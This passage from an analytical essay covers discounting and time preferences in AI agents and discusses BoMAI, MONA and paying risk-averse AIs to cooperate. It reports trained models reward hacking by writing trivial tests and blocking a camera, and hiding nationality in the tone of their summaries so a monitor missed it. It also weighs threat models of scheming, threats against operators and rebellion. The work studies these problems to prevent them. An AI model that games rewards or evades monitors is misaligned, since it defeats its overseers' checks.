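I think the result about work is the most serious obstacle, because overseers mostly want work done. If each step is a burden to the agent, a long contract built around its false forecast concentrates the work at the end. The closest human case is employment. In *Long-term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*, Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz describe an employer who motivates naive workers with a "virtual" contract that they plan to choose later but never do. Such an employer can keep these workers worse off than they would be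 elsewhere.

### Is it honest?

A principal that uses a decoy knows that the agent misjudges itself, doesn't tell it, and designs the contract around the error. Kőszegi's review *Behavioral Contract Theory* uses the term "exploitative contracting" for contracts designed mainly to profit from people's mistakes. An overseer of AI has a further reason to be uneasy about decoys, because it usually wants accurate forecasts from the agent, and a decoy gives it an interest in keeping one of them false.

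The reply is that nobody lies, because an agent that waited for the 25/9 would get it. When firms compete, the naive consumer is even better off, judged by its long-run preferences, than a sophisticated one who arranges its own affairs.

That reply is right about the outcome in one favorable case, but the arrangement still depends on the principal not disclosing its plans. If the principal told the consumer what it was going to do at date 2, and the consumer believed this, the consumer would choose the rigid contract. Where the principal has market power, the same nondisclosure leaves the consumer worse off by either set of preferences.

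The principal can also get a better result without deceiving the agent. Gottlieb and Zhang note that a sophisticated agent that signs *before* the first date of spending would commit to the best long-run plan. β cancels out when the choice is made a day earlier, so the consumer in the example would choose 1/3 for each date. This works for any β, so the principal doesn't need to know it. A naive agent would accept the same plan if nobody tempted it with a decoy. The designer of a software agent can often settle the plan before the work starts, but the plan must be binding, so it can't be changed when something unexpected happens.

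## Training agents to look only a short way ahead

Designers usually want a present-biased agent to take the future more seriously, but some safety researchers want agents to give it less weight. An AI system that set out to deceive its overseers or gather power would usually have to give something up now for a larger gain later, so an agent that gave little weight to later gains would have little reason to try.

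*Can time preferences make AI safe?*, a short forum post whose writer claims no expertise, proposes an AI that only answers questions and values nothing that happens after a fixed date. Such an AI would gain nothing from a deception that benefited it only after that date. It might even reveal the deception to its overseers if doing so brought it a benefit before then.

### Steepness and shape

Suppose a scheme requires an agent to give up one unit of reward now for a reward later. The table shows how large the later reward must be to tempt four kinds of agent.

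| Delay in steps | Exponential, γ = 0.9 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Present-biased, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | Counts the next 10 steps equally, then nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 11 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 34 | 36 | 35 | 2.8 | No payoff is enough |
| 100 | about 37,600 | 101 | 5.5 | No payoff is enough |

With delays of ten steps or fewer, the hyperbolic agent looks more impatient than the exponential one. From 34 steps onward it is more patient, and at 100 steps a payoff of a few hundred would tempt it but not the exponential agent. A test with a single short delay can miss the difference completely. For example, an exponential agent with γ = 0.5 and a hyperbolic one with k = 1 both require twice the reward to wait one step, but to wait 100 steps the exponential agent requires about 10³⁰ times the reward and the hyperbolic agent requires 101 times.

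The gap between the two agents widens as the payoff grows. The exponential agent with γ = 0.9 will wait at most 131 steps for a payoff of a million, while the hyperbolic agent will wait almost a million steps. If the payoff becomes a thousand times larger, the exponential agent will wait about 66 steps longer and the hyperbolic agent a thousand times as long. Lasting gains widen the gap further. If a scheme takes 100 steps and then brings one unit at every step up to step 10,000, the hyperbolic agent values it at about 4.6 immediate units and the exponential agent at less than 0.0003.

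The agent with the ten-step cutoff looks the most patient of the four in a short test, but it is the only one that ignores distant payoffs, however large. (It has the same kind of moving horizon that kept an earlier agent from ever collecting its reward.) Anyone relying on an agent's impatience for safety therefore needs to know how it treats delays as long as the schemes they are worried about. The discount rates researchers have measured in language models come from hypothetical questions about money and aren't enough to establish this.

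Even steep exponential discounting deters only schemes that are slow and require the agent to give up reward. The factor γ applies per step, so if a more capable agent could carry out the 100-step scheme in 20 steps, the later reward needed to tempt it would fall from 37,600 to about 8. If the agent gives up nothing by starting the scheme, any weight above zero on later reward is enough to tempt it. An agent may also gather power without looking far ahead, because some ways of doing so bring immediate reward. If extra computers raise its reward today and also help it get more computers tomorrow, it will keep acquiring them for today's reward alone.

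### One episode at a time

A cutoff is safer if the agent cannot affect the outside world until all its rewards are settled. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes such an agent, called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step.

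BoMAI gives equal weight to every reward in the current episode and no weight to later ones. This is the fixed-end discounting described earlier, which is time-consistent, so the agent keeps to its plan throughout an episode. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, who must leave the room before acting on what it has written. By then the agent has received all the reward it was trying to maximize, so power outside the room would not help it get more.

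Cohen and colleagues spend much of the paper closing a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn what produces its reward, and it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then gain by tricking the operator into starting something that later altered the memory. To prevent this, they make the agent favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that any accurate model in which outside events affect the current episode's reward needs more memory than a model of the room alone. Under that assumption, they prove that a severe enough memory penalty brings the probability that the agent will eventually use only harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

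The proof doesn't cover the period before the agent has learned enough. For that period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They argue that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also prove that the agent will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes. But nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

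An agent that has no preferences about the outside world is also indifferent to harm there. Cohen and colleagues consider whether BoMAI might threaten the operator with an outside disaster unless it got a high reward. They think such a threat would have little effect, because the agent could act only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving. They worry less about the agent giving convincing but wrong answers, since the operator can start another episode and ask for the best argument against the first answer. This check works only if the operator notices the error before acting on the answer.

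### Approval in place of foresight

An agent that cares only about the current episode can still scheme within it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) shorten the horizon to a single step. They aim to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a later one.

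In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent toward the action a in situation s that maximizes

r(s, a) + expected value of (γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …)

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces everything after the first term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is an overseer's judgment of how much the action will help later. For the training algorithm, this is the same as setting γ to 0, because all the foresight comes from the overseer. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its results, because if they affected the approval, the agent could again earn reward now for setting up a hack.

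Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The share of tests that the code passed counted ten times as much as the score for the tests themselves.

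Suppose the model's code passes every test in a trivial set but only 70 percent of a thorough set. In ordinary training, the model gets 0.1 for writing either set plus the share of tests its code passes. Trivial tests therefore give a total reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and thorough ones 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step on the 0.1 alone, which is the same for both sets, so the model gains nothing by making its later task easier.

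After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model, when asked for code that sorts a list, wrote the same test ten times using a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA-trained model just called Python's sorting function. Ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the models' own tests but lower scores on a hidden set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, because otherwise it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

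In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. It received a reward of 1 for matching the recorded decision and −1 otherwise. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The best possible average reward without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA-trained model averaged about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained model scored well above that.

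A monitor that penalized any hint of nationality almost never flagged either model. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched only the stated nationality, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's score hardly changed. The monitor probably did not cause the ordinarily trained model to disguise its reasoning, because the model still used tone in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them.

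The third environment is a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data Farquhar and colleagues released, an ordinarily trained network hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent.

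MONA not only kept agents from learning the hack but also removed it from an agent that had already learned it. Farquhar and colleagues started one network from a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training replaced this with the intended behavior.

### The overseer's foresight becomes the limit

An agent trained one step at a time can still do useful work that needs a long plan if the overseer approves of the steps that lead there. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare this to language models that learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs. A reader asked in the comments how the method would work for an agent that operates a computer, and the reply used the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu page, but would then approve going back and clicking on the booking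 page, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

For this reason, the planning horizon in MONA, which describes which consequences count, is different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes for new systems. METR's figure measures ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A model trained with MONA could in principle finish a task that takes a person a day, even though its training never rewarded one step for what happened at the next. A rising METR figure therefore doesn't show that models have begun to give weight to more distant outcomes.

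MONA limits how good the agent's plans can be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent will do at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could truly expect to earn from then on. At every step, the agent picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterward. If the overseer had perfect foresight, the agent would act optimally. But it will not learn a brilliant action that the overseer mistakes for a blunder. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert onlookers in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They accept this limit for future systems that may find strategies nobody can evaluate. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

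The overseer's discounting also passes to the agent, though Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss this. In the earlier choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, an overseer who discounts hyperbolically would approve of preparing for the 30 on Monday but of taking the 16 on Tuesday. An agent that followed these approvals would show the preference reversal even with no discount curve of its own. Asking the overseer to score all steps by their value on one fixed date would prevent the reversal.

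The method forbids showing the overseer results, although that is the obvious way to improve its foresight. Farquhar and colleagues tried a partial version in the loan task. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the outcome as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it. The researchers expect a prediction market to have the same weakness, since traders who spotted the hidden signal would bet on a high reward without explaining why.

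In the grid environment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, so those results don't show what happens when the overseer has to work out which actions are good. Heath tested this by training simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to the hack, and using the difference between the two predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of episodes.

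This result is hard to interpret because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything will also fail at hacking. Longer training might bring back the intended behavior, the hack, or both, so the pilot can't separate the effect of weaker approval from that of much shorter training.

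Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode. In the grid, an agent with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but too long a horizon brought back the hack. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, though. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91 because it chooses a path that turns out badly later.

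The size of a step matters just as much, because MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. In the programming task, models sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this, but MONA alone would not have. Steps as small as a single click are easy for the overseer to judge, but there are an enormous number of them, while a step as long as a day's work gives the agent room to carry out an entire scheme within it.

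### Goals that outlast the training

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing the MONA objective has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control any later state or reward. But MONA only limits what training rewards, and the proof doesn't apply if the trained agent ends up wanting something else. Likewise, the discount factor γ used in training doesn't settle what the trained agent cares about.

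Farquhar and colleagues concede in their post that an agent might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits its later selves to a course that serves its goals. Training would not reward this, but the kind of agent that does well in training might also be the kind that thinks it is a good idea. They don't think this is bound to happen, and they expect designers to have finer control over how an AI relates to its later selves than people have over how they relate to their own.

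A reader of the post pointed out a parallel with economic models of successive generations, in which each generation maximizes its own welfare and may try to constrain the next. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that the problems are related. They hoped that the overseer's approval would keep the agent's steps directed at the same end, but thought conflict was possible if the overseer was bad enough. The sophisticated agents described earlier also constrain their later selves when they use a commitment device. An agent with a one-step objective and no other goals would never use one, so an attempt to bind its later steps would be a warning that it had acquired longer-term aims.

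The camera experiment gives some reassurance, since training removed a hack that the agent had already learned. But blocking the camera received a low approval score each time. If an agent had a distant aim and took only approved actions while waiting for an opportunity, it would earn the same reward as an agent without that aim, so training would not select against the aim. A language model may also have picked up long-term aims in training before MONA was applied. The results are therefore better evidence about which schemes an agent will learn from its rewards than about which it might already have.

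### Paying an agent to behave

Impatience also makes some of the overseer's incentives ineffective. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers pay AI systems for cooperating, so that a system with bad goals has something to lose by rebelling. Promises of later payment would do little to motivate an agent that hardly values the future.

The proposal depends on training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. An agent that is neutral about risk and sees an even chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as its price for cooperating. The paper recommends this utility function instead, where w is the agent's wealth in dollars:

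u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63 and no fortune is worth more than 1. The agent prefers $40 for certain, worth 0.33, to an even chance of $100 or nothing, worth 0.32. Now give it a choice between rebelling, with a 50 percent chance of gaining vast wealth, and cooperating, with a 51 percent chance that its developers really pay what they promised. Rebelling is worth 0.50, so the payment x must satisfy

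0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which requires about $394. If the agent were 90 percent sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough.

The $394 is the present value of all future payments, so the daily wage it represents depends on how patient the agent is. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the wage is about 10 cents a day. It rises to nearly $40 a day if the agent discounts at 10 percent a *day*. That is still affordable, but *Risk-Averse AIs* also suggests postponing much of an AI's pay until its developers are richer, and such an impatient agent would see almost no value in money that arrived a year later. A designer who wants to make such deals should therefore not make the agent very impatient.

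An impatient agent may also act rashly, taking a small gain now and ignoring the damage that follows. If it has bad goals, this could make them easier to notice, since it would be less willing to behave well for years while waiting for a better chance. Whether that helps depends on how much harm its first attempt can do. Too much risk aversion causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent can steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk aversion, α, is 0.01 but steals if α is 1, because $10 is then worth almost as much to it as any larger sum.

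Risk aversion addresses the weakness of hyperbolic discounting better than more impatience would. The hyperbolic agent in the table could give up an immediate reward for one 100 steps away if the later reward were 101 times as valuable, and control of the universe would easily be that valuable to a risk-neutral agent. For an agent with α = 0.01, no prize has a utility above 1, so an immediate payment with a utility of 1/101, or about one dollar, would outweigh even a certain takeover 100 steps away. This approach combines two separate proposals and assumes that training can produce both preferences as specified.

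*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that the target is at least broad. An agent with α = 0.000001, nearly neutral about gambles of $1,000, would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. But no payment works if the agent thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than its developers are to pay. If it gives the rebellion a 95 percent chance of success and the developers a 90 percent chance of paying, cooperating can never be worth more than 0.90 to it, however much they offer. The paper therefore recommends making such deals with earlier and weaker systems, which would have more reason to doubt they could win, and paying them to reveal bad goals or to help make later systems safe.
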